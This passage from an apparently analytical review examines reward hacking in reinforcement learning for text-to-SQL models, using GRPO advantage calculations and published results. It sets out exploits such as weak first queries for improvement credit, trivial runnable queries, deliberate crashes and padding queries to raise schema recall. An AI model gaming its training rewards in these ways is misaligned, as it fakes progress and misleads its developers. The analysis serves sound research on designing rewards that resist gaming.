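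On questions that the policy can't answer, a rollout can earn more reward by starting with a weak query. Both rollouts in the lower half of the table end with an equally good query, but the one that began badly earns more than twice as much. If it is the only rollout in a group of eight that improves, its advantage is +2.65. This matters even if the policy plans nothing, because first queries vary in quality by chance and the update reinforces the whole rollout, including the weak first query.

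The test results suggest that this did little harm under the full reward. Zhang and colleagues test their models on a single attempt without hints, as in the first attempt in training, so a policy that had learned to start badly would do badly on the test. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 64.3% on BIRD, up from 52.3% before training. The share of its Spider queries with structural errors, averaged over four kinds of clause, fell from 34.6% to 29.0%.

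Without the halving, the training reward kept rising, but accuracy on BIRD was 47.5%, lower than before training. On Spider it was 61.3%, compared with 79.7% for the untrained model. The average number of attempts fell at first, then returned to a high level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy came to depend on the hints, since it had no incentive to get the first query right.

The table supports a stronger explanation. Without the halving, a correct second attempt earned more than a correct first attempt, so the reward favoured delay. This would help explain why first attempts became worse than the untrained model's instead of just failing to improve. It is still an inference, because the paper doesn't describe the first queries or say whether the policy learned to weaken them for the larger reward. Either way, the policy earned more reward in training by relying on help it wouldn't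 have in use, which makes this the closest parallel to CodeGemma's hack.

The improvement term's contribution is also hard to determine when the halving is in place. A version with one attempt per question, no improvement term and no hints reached 61.2% on BIRD, 3.1 points below the full method. Because the hints were also missing, the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect.

Rewarding progress would be safer if it were measured from a starting point that the policy can't influence, such as a query from the untrained model. The policy would then gain nothing by starting badly. If all rollouts in a group share that starting point, and there is no separate penalty for failing to improve, this is the same as rewarding the quality of the last query. Subtracting the starting score changes every reward by the same amount, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts the group's average.

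### Credit and penalties for every change

Li and colleagues also reward change across turns, but they look at every step. Their program gives each query in a rollout a column-set score and computes one reward for the whole rollout from how the scores change, with falls weighted 1.5 times as heavily as rises. This is meant to stop a policy from spoiling a good query to earn credit for repairing it. Going from right to wrong subtracts 1.5 and going back adds 1, so doing both lowers the reward by 0.5, whereas with equal weights the two changes would cancel out.

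With equal weights, the model repeated itself in needless loops, and accuracy on BIRD was 60.1% instead of 64.2%. Even then, the loops gained nothing from the changes in score, so they look more like aimless repetition than reward hacking. The preprint claims to prove that unequal weights rule out loops, but the published version presents the argument only as motivation for the design, because real training doesn't meet its assumptions.

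The heavier penalty for a fall does nothing about a weak start, since a rollout that goes from wrong to right contains no fall. The paper lists the total reward for various sequences when each query simply counts as right or wrong:

| Queries in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 |
| Wrong, right | 0.90 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.80 |
| Right, right | 0.70 |
| Right, wrong, right | 0.30 |
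| Wrong | 0.00 |
| Wrong, wrong | −0.10 |
| Right, wrong | −0.60 |

A policy that stops as soon as it is right loses 0.10 by starting with a wrong query. A policy that always writes a second query gains 0.20 by doing so, because it earns 0.90 if the first query is wrong and 0.70 if both are right. In *Progress-SQL*, a weak first query can increase the reward even on questions that the policy never gets right. Here it can't when queries are scored only as right or wrong, but it might with column-set scores, because a rise from zero to a partial match also counts.

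According to the preprint, the model trained with the trajectory reward almost always wrote more than one query, while a model trained without it used one, two or three turns more evenly. This is surprising, because the table gives the highest reward to a single correct query. The same appendix gives a penalty of only 0.0001 per turn, although the rewards in the table fall by 0.1 with each extra wrong query. If training used the smaller figure, starting with a wrong query may have barely lowered the reward.

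Under these rewards, a policy that always takes a second turn would gain from a wrong first query, but the paper doesn't report how often first queries were right. The policy might instead use its first query to see how a column stores its values, which is sensible, but column-set matching would usually score that query as wrong. Adding the trajectory reward raised final accuracy on BIRD from 62.5% to 64.2% when both versions used column-set scores. Someone would have to read the first queries to find out whether the policy was inspecting the data or withholding a correct answer to gain reward.

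## Do rewards for valid syntax, format and tool use teach queries that merely run?

A query earns partial credit for its result only if it returns at least some of the right values, but many rewards also include terms that don't depend on the answer. These terms give credit for running without an error, following the required layout, using tools, or finishing quickly. Published measurements show little sign that they teach a policy to answer hard questions with safe but useless queries, though in theory they could. A better-documented problem occurs in multi-turn training, where rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces the malformed steps that came before it.

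### What a wrong query earns for running

Yao and colleagues use the simplest version, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0.1 for a wrong query that runs, and 0 for a query that fails to run.

In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 0.2 to a wrong query that runs. Their policy starts without the schema and has to look it up. It takes four kinds of step: exploring the database, proposing the tables and columns to use, generating a trial query, and confirming the final one. A rollout gets another 0.1 if it includes all four, follows the format and never triggers a database error.

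*ReEx-SQL* gives up to 12 points, including 3 for a query that runs, another 3 for the right result and 2 for format. *SQL-Trail* (Hua, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 points for the right result, up to 2 for finishing in few turns, and up to 1 each for running, format, the right tables and columns, and wording close to the gold query. *MTIR-SQL* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 1 point for a wrong result. *DualSQL* (Chen and colleagues) gives 0.1 points for any well-formed wrong answer, whether or not its query runs.

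The table adds up the terms for format, running and correctness, assuming that the output is well formed:

| Reward | Fails to run | Runs, wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Jian and colleagues | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| *ReEx-SQL* | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Hua and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

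SQL-R1's reward also has terms for syntax, format and length, according to an overview by Yao and colleagues. The gated reward in *Think2SQL* has a floor of 0.1.

### Why a small payment can count in full

Most of these rewards are much smaller than the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO can make them count just as much, as the earlier example of a 0.1 bonus showed. Jian and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question. Suppose seven queries crash and earn 0, while one runs but returns the wrong answer and earns 0.2 (leaving out the format term). The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.066, so the query that runs has an advantage of 0.175 / 0.066 ≈ 2.65. A correct query that earned 1 would have the same advantage if the other seven earned 0.

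The next table shows how this changes when other rollouts are correct, and when the formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does:

| Group of eight | Query | GRPO | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 crash, 1 runs but is wrong | Runs but is wrong | +2.65 | +0.175 |
| 7 crash, 1 correct | Correct | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| 6 crash, 1 runs but is wrong, 1 correct | Runs but is wrong | +0.15 | +0.05 |
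| 6 crash, 1 runs but is wrong, 1 correct | Correct | +2.59 | +0.85 |
| 5 crash, 1 runs but is wrong, 2 correct | Runs but is wrong | −0.18 | −0.075 |

Without the division, the update still favors the wrong query, but only a fifth as strongly as it would favor a correct one. A single correct rollout has a bigger effect, because it almost cancels the wrong query's advantage, and a second correct rollout makes that advantage negative.

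In general, suppose that $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct and earn 1, $m$ run but are wrong and earn $b$ each, and the rest earn nothing. The wrong queries that run have a positive advantage when $b$ exceeds the group's mean, which works out as

$$b\,(G - m) > k.$$

When no rollout is correct, $k$ is zero and any positive $b$ satisfies this condition, so shrinking the bonus from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't help. With one correct rollout, a bonus of 0.1 is small enough to make the advantage negative in a group of eight, but not in a group of 16, the size that Yao and colleagues use.

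This predicts trouble on hard questions. Take "Which customer's spending grew most from 2022 to 2023?" A good answer has to total the orders by customer and year and then compare the years. A policy that attempts this may get the logic right but misspell a column, and earn nothing. Meanwhile,

`SELECT customer_id FROM Orders LIMIT 1`

always runs. If every serious attempt in the group crashes, the update reinforces this query as strongly as it would a correct one.

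This pressure disappears when all eight queries run and all are wrong, because they earn the same 0.2 and every advantage is zero. The term favors a trivial query over one that crashes, but not over an elaborate wrong query that also runs. It should therefore matter most early in training, or with weak models that often write invalid SQL.

### What happened in training

Yao and colleagues come closest to observing this directly. They tried several reward designs and found that finer-grained rewards led to "lazy" behaviors, in which models optimized for short-term reward instead of correct answers. They give no figures or example queries, so it isn't clear whether these models wrote trivial SQL or did something else. Their own reward still gave 0.1 for a query that ran.

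Hua and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured how often queries ran as well as how often they were correct. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 example rollouts and then applied reinforcement learning on 1,027 questions. The results below are for BIRD's development set, with one answer per question. The last column is the difference between the other two:

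| Model | Runs (%) | Correct (%) | Runs but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6 | 49.1 | 40.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 97.8 | 57.8 | 40.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, all terms | 97.8 | 60.1 | 37.7 |
| Same, without the syntax term | 96.9 | 59.1 | 37.8 |
| Same, without the correct-result term | 97.5 | 57.9 | 39.6 |

The last column fell slightly, whereas it would have risen if the policy had learned to write queries that merely run. Nearly all of the increase in valid queries came from fine-tuning, and accuracy rose by about as much. By the time reinforcement learning began, the policy had little left to learn from the syntax term. If 97.8% of queries run, all six in a group would run about 87% of the time, and the term would then cancel out.

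When the model was trained without the reward for correct results, its accuracy was 57.9%, practically the same as after fine-tuning. However, its majority-vote accuracy over eight samples rose from 58.7% to 62.8%. The rewards for matching the gold query's tables and wording may explain that gain, since they carry some information about the right answer.

These figures are averages over all questions. Hua and colleagues don't break down the share of valid queries by difficulty, so a shift to safe queries on a few very hard questions could go unnoticed.

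Xu and colleagues ran a stricter test with a 4-billion-parameter model. They removed the reward for correct results and kept only those for format and for running, so `SELECT 1` would have earned the maximum. The trained model still answered 58.8% of BIRD's development questions correctly, compared with 47.6% before training and 63.1% when trained with all three rewards. Learning to produce well-formed, runnable queries thus seems to account for most of the improvement.

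That is a surprisingly large gain from a reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The filter that removed low-quality rollouts may have supplied some information about correctness, but the paper doesn't define its quality score, so we can't tell. The policy didn't collapse into trivial queries, probably because, as described above, this reward gives no training signal once every query in a group runs.

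The most common mistakes that remain after training also look like failed attempts to answer the question rather than safe queries that merely run. Jian and colleagues classified 144 wrong answers from their trained 8-billion-parameter model. Only one had a syntax error, and three used tables or columns that don't exist. The most common errors were wrong filters (36 cases) and wrong columns (26).

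However, more runnable queries don't always mean more correct ones. In a pilot study without training, Jian and colleagues compared a free-form procedure with one that first made the model test a query and commit to verified columns. With the second procedure, references to non-existent tables and columns fell from 26.4% of failures to 2.8%, but the number of queries with faulty logic rose from 268 to 330. Some queries that would have crashed now ran and gave the wrong answer, though the cause here was the procedure rather than a reward.

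In *ReEx-SQL*, the share of syntax errors fell from 4.5% to 1.9% when the policy could run intermediate queries, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 63.4%. Both versions received the same reward for a query that ran, so that reward can't explain the difference.

### When crashing earns more than a wrong answer

The reward in *MTIR-SQL* scores a query that runs but returns the wrong result lower than one that doesn't run. It adds 0.1 if the format is correct and subtracts 0.1 if it isn't, then adds 0.1 if the query runs and subtracts 0.1 if it doesn't. A correct result adds 1, a wrong result subtracts 1, and a query that doesn't run gets 0 for its result. A well-formed query that doesn't run scores 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0, while a well-formed query that runs but is wrong scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. Output in the wrong format scores −0.1, which is also better than −0.8.

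If a query that runs has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$1.2\,p - 0.8\,(1 - p) = 2p - 0.8,$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 0.4. On questions that hard, a policy would earn more by writing a query that crashes. Xu and colleagues sample five rollouts per question. If four of them run and are wrong and the fifth crashes, the one that crashes has an advantage of +2.

The paper doesn't report how often queries failed to run, so it gives no direct evidence that the policy learned to crash rather than answer wrongly. Two results are consistent with this. Removing the reward term for running widened the reward gap between crashing and answering wrongly from 0.8 to 1.0, and accuracy fell from 63.1% to 59.4%. Adding the filter, described as discarding invalid rollouts, raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.1%. If the filter discarded queries that crashed, it also removed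 the reward for crashing, because discarded rollouts don't affect the update. But the filtered version also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the gain may have another cause.

Chen and colleagues guard against the same kind of reversal in DualSQL. Its length penalty, which applies only to well-formed output, grows from 0 to 0.2 as a rollout approaches the limit of about 32,000 tokens. A well-formed wrong answer at the limit would score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, below the 0 for malformed output, so the policy could gain by breaking the format. To prevent this, they raise every negative reward to 0.

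### Format errors that ride on right answers

Rewards for form also need to account for errors in the middle of a rollout. Suppose a policy sends a malformed tool call in its second turn, receives an error message, corrects the call and then gives the right answer. The rollout earns full reward, and because all its tokens share one advantage, the update makes malformed calls more likely too.

Chen and colleagues trained one model to do both schema linking and SQL writing, and describe a form of reward hacking in which the policy learns that format errors are acceptable if the final answer is right. The rewarded queries do answer the question, but the errors build up until the policy can no longer complete a rollout. In preliminary runs, training often collapsed into misused format markers, endless loops and invalid tool calls. A standard correction for mismatches between the model that generates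 rollouts and the model being updated didn't prevent the collapse.

The remedy has three parts. Every turn must pass a strict check. The policy must write some reasoning, followed by either a valid tool call or a single final answer. It may not repeat an identical tool call, and text after the final answer may not take up more than half of the turn. This last rule stops the policy from adding endless explanations after it answers.

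A violation ends the rollout immediately, so the policy can't go on to reach a correct answer and collect the reward. In the example above, the rollout would stop at the malformed call and receive no reward.

When a malformed call stops the rollout, the zero reward would normally count against every turn, including any sensible first turn. Chen and colleagues therefore use loss masking to leave the earlier turns out of the update, so that only the turn with the malformed call becomes less likely.

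They trained the model with and without these guardrails and tracked accuracy on BIRD's development set. The run without them collapsed, while the run with them kept improving. The comparison tested all three guardrails together and appears to rest on one run per setting, so it doesn't show which of them was necessary. They also don't report how often rollouts with format errors earned full reward before the collapse.

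The guardrails may have a drawback. At test time, the model receives an error message after a bad tool call and can try again. In training it gets neither the message nor a second try, so it can't practice recovering from its own format errors.

Filtering, as in *MTIR-SQL*, is a milder alternative because discarding a rollout with a malformed step avoids reinforcing that step but doesn't discourage it. Increasing the format reward is no substitute. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.5%, and at 0.3 it was 61.2%.

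### Paying for more turns, or fewer

Designers disagree about whether a policy should explore more or less. *ReEx-SQL* pays for exploration when the final answer is wrong. If $n$ is the number of interactions with the database, the exploration term is

$$R_{\text{expl}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any exploratory query is repeated,} \\ 1 & \text{if the final result is right,} \\ \sigma(n) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

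where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises toward 1. With the standard logistic function, it is 0.50 for no interactions, 0.73 for one and 0.98 for four. The term has a weight of 2, so a wrong answer gains about half a point by going from one exploratory query to four.

When a policy is going to fail, the term rewards it for running more queries, useful or not. The rule against repeats is easy to satisfy, since changing `LIMIT 3` to `LIMIT 4` counts as a new query. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and otherwise score the same. If one runs four exploratory queries and the other seven run one each, the one with four gets an advantage of +2.65.

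Raising the weight of the term from 0.5 to 2 led to more interactions and longer responses during training, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.0%. Removing the term lowered accuracy to 59.2%, and the policy interacted less as training went on. So some of the extra queries were probably useful, although the paper doesn't measure how many.

Hua and colleagues instead reward finishing in fewer turns. A rollout earns 2 points if it finishes a simple question within two turns or a medium one within three, even if the answer is wrong. On a hard question, it earns the 2 points only if the answer is right and it finishes before the ten-turn limit. A quick wrong answer to a simple question still earns less than a slow right one, which gets 5 points for the result. But if all six rollouts in a group are wrong on a simple or medium question, the update favors those that finished in time.

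Removing the reward for using fewer turns increased the average from 2.26 turns per question to 3.19, while accuracy fell from 60.1% to 59.3%. The reward therefore saved almost one turn per question with no apparent loss of accuracy. Rewarding more turns and rewarding fewer both seemed to help slightly, by 1.7 and 0.8 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, given how much Rai and colleagues' results varied with the random seed.

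A limit on turns can be too high as well as too low. Jian and colleagues, whose reward includes no bonus for brevity, found that accuracy improved when they raised the training limit from 8 turns to 10. With a limit of 12, the average number of turns jumped and accuracy dropped sharply.

They also saw a policy meet the format requirement with as little exploration as possible. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning, their 4-billion-parameter model learned to request every table and column in its first turn and finish in roughly four actions, the minimum for a rollout that must include four kinds of step. The model still answered 59.9% of BIRD's development questions correctly, compared with 64.9% with fine-tuning. But requesting everything defeated the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to explore selectively when a database is too large to read in full.

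### A tool bonus for everyone, or only for right answers

Chen and colleagues wanted to stop their policy from answering in a single turn without consulting the database. They add 0.1 for using tools, but only if the final query is correct. This is a coupled reward, an extra term that depends on a right answer. The alternative is to pay the bonus to every rollout that uses a tool. The table compares the advantage of the one rollout in a group of eight that used a tool, with 1 point for a right answer:

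| Group of eight | Bonus for any tool use | Bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one used a tool | +2.65 | 0 |
| One correct without a tool, one wrong with a tool, six wrong without | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| All correct, one used a tool | +2.65 | +2.65 |

When every answer is wrong, the unconditional bonus reinforces a pointless tool call as strongly as a correct answer, while the coupled bonus produces no update. The exploration term in *ReEx-SQL* has the same weakness as the unconditional bonus. The turn reward in *SQL-Trail* has this weakness on simple and medium questions but not on hard ones, where a policy is most likely to fail.

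Coupling doesn't help when every answer is right. The policy then learns to call a tool on questions it could have answered without one, and a trivial call such as `SELECT 1` would earn the bonus. This wastes time but doesn't reward a wrong answer. DualSQL shows little sign of excess calls. Its trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.76 tool calls while writing each query, 1.22 of them to run SQL. The bonus may not be the main reason for those calls, because the prompt also includes an instruction to run the query at least once before submitting it.

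## Can credit for the right tables, columns or wording be earned without answering?

Some reward terms check whether the generated query uses the same tables and columns as the gold query, or has similar wording or structure, instead of comparing the two queries' results. All of these terms can give high scores to wrong queries, and most can give low scores to correct ones. The clearest harm in training came when Jian and colleagues rewarded a policy for finding the right tables and columns whether or not its final query was correct.

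### Five queries under three formulas

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, score the overlap in tables and columns by Jaccard similarity, whereas the schema term in *ReEx-SQL* is a recall. If $S$ is the set of tables and columns in the generated query and $S^*$ the set in the gold query, then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S \cap S^*|}{|S \cup S^*|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}.$$

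Pourreza and colleagues also apply the Jaccard formula to wording, using the sets of neighbouring word pairs in the two queries.

Take the question "How many customers placed an order in 2023?" The gold query, `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`, uses one table and two columns. As long as every order has a customer, this query is also correct:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT customer_id FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023 GROUP BY customer_id)`

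The table compares it with the gold query and three wrong ones:

| Query | Correct? | Schema recall | Schema Jaccard | Word-pair Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold query | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten with GROUP BY | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Year changed to 2022 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| `COUNT(*)` instead of distinct customers | No | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| `SELECT order_id, customer_id, year, amount FROM Orders` | No | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

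The query for the wrong year gets full marks on both schema scores, and its wording score is almost twice that of the correct rewrite. The last query lists every column without answering the question, but its recall is perfect. Its Jaccard score is as high as 0.60 only because the table is so small. If the database had 60 tables and columns in total and the correct query used three of them, a query that mentioned all 60 would score 3/60, or 0.05.

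These terms can also help distinguish a lucky query from a correct one. Execution match gives the lucky `COUNT(*)` query from earlier the same reward as the gold query, but all three scores in the table rank it lower.

Other text-overlap terms have the same weakness as word pairs. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one based on the longest run of matching characters. The query for 2022 differs from the gold query only in its last digit, so it would score almost as highly as the gold query.

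Schema scores can penalize correct queries too. Suppose the question is how many orders were placed in 2023 and the gold query uses `COUNT(order_id)`. A policy that writes `COUNT(*)` gets the right answer but uses only two of the three gold items and scores 0.67.

### Does recall teach a policy to add columns?

Under recall, mentioning an extra table or column never lowers the score. A policy that isn't sure whether a question involves the amount could add

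`AND (amount IS NULL OR amount IS NOT NULL)`

This condition is true of every row, so it doesn't change the result, but it adds `amount` to the columns the query uses. In a group of wrong queries, the update would then favour one that mentions every column over those that miss a needed one.

The formula allows this exploit, but *ReEx-SQL* doesn't report that its policy learned it. Removing the recall term lowered accuracy on BIRD's development set from 60.9% to 57.8%, so the term seems to have helped. The filtered schema in the prompt limits the exploit by leaving fewer irrelevant columns to add, and padding a query would also lose the separate reward for matching the gold query's text exactly.

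Chen and colleagues also favour recall, but they apply it to a different output. DualSQL's model acts as schema linker and as SQL writer in separate rollouts, and the linker's reward depends on whether anything is missing. With $p$ for precision, the share of chosen items that the gold query uses, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the choice is exactly right,} \\ 0.9 - \max(0.2 - p,\, 0) & \text{if it includes everything needed,} \\ 0.7 - \max(0.2 - p,\, 0) & \text{if it has the tables but lacks a column,} \\ 0.5 \times F_1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

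Here is what it gives in a database with 60 tables and columns, when the gold query needs three:

| Linker's choice | DualSQL reward | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| The three needed items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Those three and 12 others | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All 60 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| The table and one of two needed columns | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Selecting the whole schema always earns more reward than leaving out one needed column. This makes some sense for a schema linker, because the SQL writer may be unable to answer without a needed column, whereas extra columns only distract it.

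It also lets the linker get at least 0.70 on every question by choosing the whole schema, but the trained model didn't do this. On average, 93.1% of the items it chose were in the gold query, and it found everything needed on only 65.8% of questions. Choosing the whole schema would have found everything every time, with very low precision. By the formula, the trained linker's figures correspond to an average reward of very roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so choosing everything in a large database would have gained it little or nothing. The extra 0.1 for an exactly right choice also matters more than it appears, since GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group.

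Wen, Pan and Sun (2025), in *Schema-R1*, penalize surplus directly. Their reward for columns is

$$R_{\max} \times \text{share of needed columns found} \; - \; P_{\max} \times \text{share of chosen columns that are wrong},$$

with a similar formula for tables. If the two maxima are equal, choosing 60 columns when three are needed earns 5% of the maximum.

Their results suggest that reinforcement learning neither caused nor fixed over-selection. After training, the share of questions on which their 1.5-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right columns rose from 19.4% to 38.2%, and its "filtered accuracy" rose from 35.1% to 68.8%. If filtered accuracy counts the choices that include every needed column, about 45% of those choices had surplus columns before training and 44% had them after. The paper defines the measure only loosely, so this reading could be wrong.

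### The right columns are often not enough

A wrong filter is common, and it is harder to guard against than padding because penalizing extra content won't detect it. Two-thirds of the wrong answers that Jian and colleagues classified (96 of 144) had the right tables and columns but faulty logic. A schema term would give most of these queries full or nearly full credit. Chen and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model exactly the tables and columns in each gold query, and it still got 23.5% of BIRD's development questions wrong (though some of those gold queries are faulty).

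Credit for wording adds little, because a wrong query can still earn most of it. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues point out that a right and a wrong join condition differ by only a few tokens. Changing one column name in the middle of a query alters two word pairs. If the original query has 30 distinct pairs, the two versions share 28 of the 32 distinct pairs between them, which gives a score of 0.88.

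They also use their sensitivity measure, RES, to estimate the effect of adding schema, wording, syntax and judge terms to execution match. Sensitivity to schema errors rises from 0.35 to 0.48, but to join errors only from 0.31 to 0.34. These are rough estimates based on prompted systems, but the pattern is what one would expect from the formulas.

Pourreza and colleagues chose their weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one. But when all the rollouts are wrong, the update still reinforces the query with the best overlap, including its wrong filter as well as its right columns. They report no policy that learned to exploit this. Their model could gain little by doing so through the schema term, since its schema overlap was already 91.6% before training.

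### Comparing query plans instead of words

The correct rewrite with GROUP BY scored only 0.45 on wording because the formula treats SQL as a string of words. *Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the operations each query performs. The program Apache Calcite first translates both queries into trees whose nodes are steps such as joining two tables or filtering rows. It also reorders steps and removes redundant clauses, so differently written queries can end up with similar trees (*FuncEvalGMN*, 2024).

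A small neural network then turns the two trees into vectors. If $d$ is the distance between the vectors, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the query has a syntax error,} \\ -0.6 & \text{if Calcite can't build a tree,} \\ \max(0,\, 1 - d) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward is computed without running the query, so a coincidence in the data can't earn credit. In the paper's example, the question asks for singers aged 34 or older, and the policy writes `age > 34` instead of `age >= 34`. The singers in the table are 35, 45 and 32, so both queries return the same two people and execution match gives the wrong query credit. The two queries' trees differ whatever the ages are. A hard-coded `SELECT 3` should also score badly, because its tree contains no table.

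The network is the weak point because it has to learn which differences matter. The first version was trained on 17,664 pairs of queries labelled as equivalent or not, and it did worse than execution match as a reward. Weng and colleagues looked at cases where its score disagreed with the execution result and added 3,397 training pairs based on the mistakes they found. In all but 137 of the new pairs, the queries were not equivalent, with differences such as `>` instead of `>=` or AND instead of OR. This suggests that the network's mistakes had mostly been to score wrong queries too high. The paper doesn't report whether the policy had begun to favour such queries, so this is evidence that the reward was faulty, but not that the policy learned to exploit it.

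After retraining, the network ranked an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one 97.6% of the time on Spider and 94.1% on BIRD, slightly better than execution match on the same hand-checked pairs. Its agreement with execution results, measured in a similar way, rose from 97.6% to 98.9% during a training run. If the policy had been learning to fool the network, this agreement should have fallen. Models trained with the graph reward and with execution match did about equally well. A 6.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across Spider and BIRD was 49.3% with the graph reward and 49.2% with execution match.

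Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues rate graph matching as sensitive to wrong joins, weak on filters and unable to detect violations of BIRD's evidence notes. The `>=` cases support their rating on filters, at least before retraining. Their claim about evidence notes seems too strong, because in the earlier example of sodium-free recipes, the policy's `sodium < 5` would produce a different tree from a gold query that follows the note.

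Weng and colleagues also tested simpler scores that count matching nodes, which gives the best evidence of what happens when a reward penalizes rewording. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with execution match alone and with two additions:

| Reward | Average accuracy, Spider and BIRD (%) |
|---|---|
| Execution match | 41.3 |
| Plus matching of the queries' written syntax | 39.4 |
| Plus matching of Calcite's trees | 43.5 |

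Both additions give partial credit for structure, but only the second allows for differences in wording. The researchers suspect that the first penalized correct queries that differed in form from the gold query. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so the ranking is tentative.

Their stepwise reward has a possible loophole. It applies to queries built from a sequence of named subqueries, and after each one it measures how much of the gold tree the policy has covered so far. Like recall, it doesn't penalize extra nodes. The printed formula rewards total coverage at every step, so a policy that has covered half the tree could add a subquery that matches nothing new and earn another 0.5. The paper's description counts only newly matched nodes, which would close the loophole. The paper reports no policy that padded its queries this way.

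### Paying only when the final query is correct

A more general defence is to couple the rewards, so that a query gets schema credit only when its result is correct. For example, a query with the right columns but the wrong year gets no schema credit.

Jian and colleagues compared coupled and uncoupled schema credit in March 2026. Their schema reward scores the tables and columns that the policy proposes before it writes the query. The advantage for this reward is computed separately and affects only the steps up to the proposal, while the reward for the final result affects the whole rollout.

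They tried three versions. The first gives a reward of 1 if the proposal matches the gold query's tables and columns exactly, and 0 otherwise. The second also requires the final query to be correct. The third, which they call dense, keeps that requirement but gives partial credit for the proposal. The proposal must include every table and column needed, and the reward then falls in steps from 1 to 0.1 as surplus items lower the proposal's precision. For the question about 2023, a proposal with all four columns of Orders would receive 0.4 if tables and columns had equal weight.

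| Schema credit | Accuracy on BIRD (%) | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, always paid | 52.7 | 6.71 |
| Exact match, paid only if the query is correct | 64.5 | 5.64 |
| Partial credit, paid only if the query is correct | 64.0 | 5.03 |

Accuracy was 60.9% without a schema reward. The uncoupled credit lowered it by about 8 points, while the coupled version raised it by nearly 4.

Jian and colleagues conclude that coupling matters more than density. Coupling made a difference of 11.8 points (about 180 questions), which is probably too large to be chance. The difference between exact and partial credit was 0.5 points (about eight questions), which could easily be chance. But they didn't test partial credit without coupling, so the experiment shows the effect of coupling only for exact matches and the effect of density only for coupled rewards.

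The paper attributes the drop to uncoupled credit encouraging redundant exploration. The longer rollouts fit this explanation. Listing every column can't be the cause, since the reward required an exact match. More likely, the policy used too many of its limited turns on getting the proposal right and too few on the query. The paper doesn't report how often proposals were right under each version, so it is unclear whether the policy earned more schema credit as its answers got worse. If it did, this would count as a reward hack.

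In their best run, Jian and colleagues multiplied the schema part of the update by 0.25. Raising this to 0.375 cut accuracy to 54.2% and sharply increased the number of turns. Their default was coupled credit, which a policy can't collect by exploring forever, so this looks more like an unbalanced update than an exploit. Adding the schema reward to the final reward, without a separate advantage, gave 58.7% accuracy.

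Uncoupled credit hasn't always been harmful in other systems. The schema recall term in *ReEx-SQL* and the linker's reward in DualSQL both ignore whether the final query is correct, and neither seems to have hurt. In *ReEx-SQL*, the recall term is worth at most 1 point out of 12, so a correct result easily outweighs it. In DualSQL, the linker and the SQL writer work in separate rollouts, so choosing columns doesn't use up the writer's turns. Uncoupled credit may be most dangerous when its advantage is computed separately and the policy earns it in the same rollout that has to produce the answer.

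### What coupling costs

Suppose four of eight rollouts propose exactly the right tables and columns, but only one of them writes a correct query. Uncoupled credit gives all four proposals an advantage of +1. Coupled credit gives +2.65 to the proposal that led to the correct query and −0.38 to the other three, although they were just as good. The update then discourages sound exploration because of a later mistake, the problem that separate advantages were meant to avoid.

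Coupling also does not solve the problem of equivalent queries. If all eight rollouts are correct but only one uses the same columns as the gold query, that one gets +2.65 and the rest get −0.38.

The largest drawback arises when every rollout in a group fails. The policy then gets no schema credit and learns nothing from having found the right tables, even though designers add partial credit specifically for these groups. If a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of groups. If it answers correctly 30% of the time, all eight fail in 6% of groups.

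This drawback was probably modest for Jian and colleagues, because supervised fine-tuning had already brought their 4-billion-parameter model to 46.2% on BIRD before reinforcement learning began. A model as weak as the one Rai and colleagues started with would seldom earn coupled schema credit, so its developers would have to fine-tune it first, choose easier questions, or accept the risks of uncoupled credit.

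## What does a language-model judge add to the reward, and can it be gamed?

When every rollout for a question fails, execution match can't rank them, and the reward terms for schema and wording rank them only by resemblance to the gold query. A judge, a second language model that scores the query, could in principle rank failed queries by how well they answer the question.

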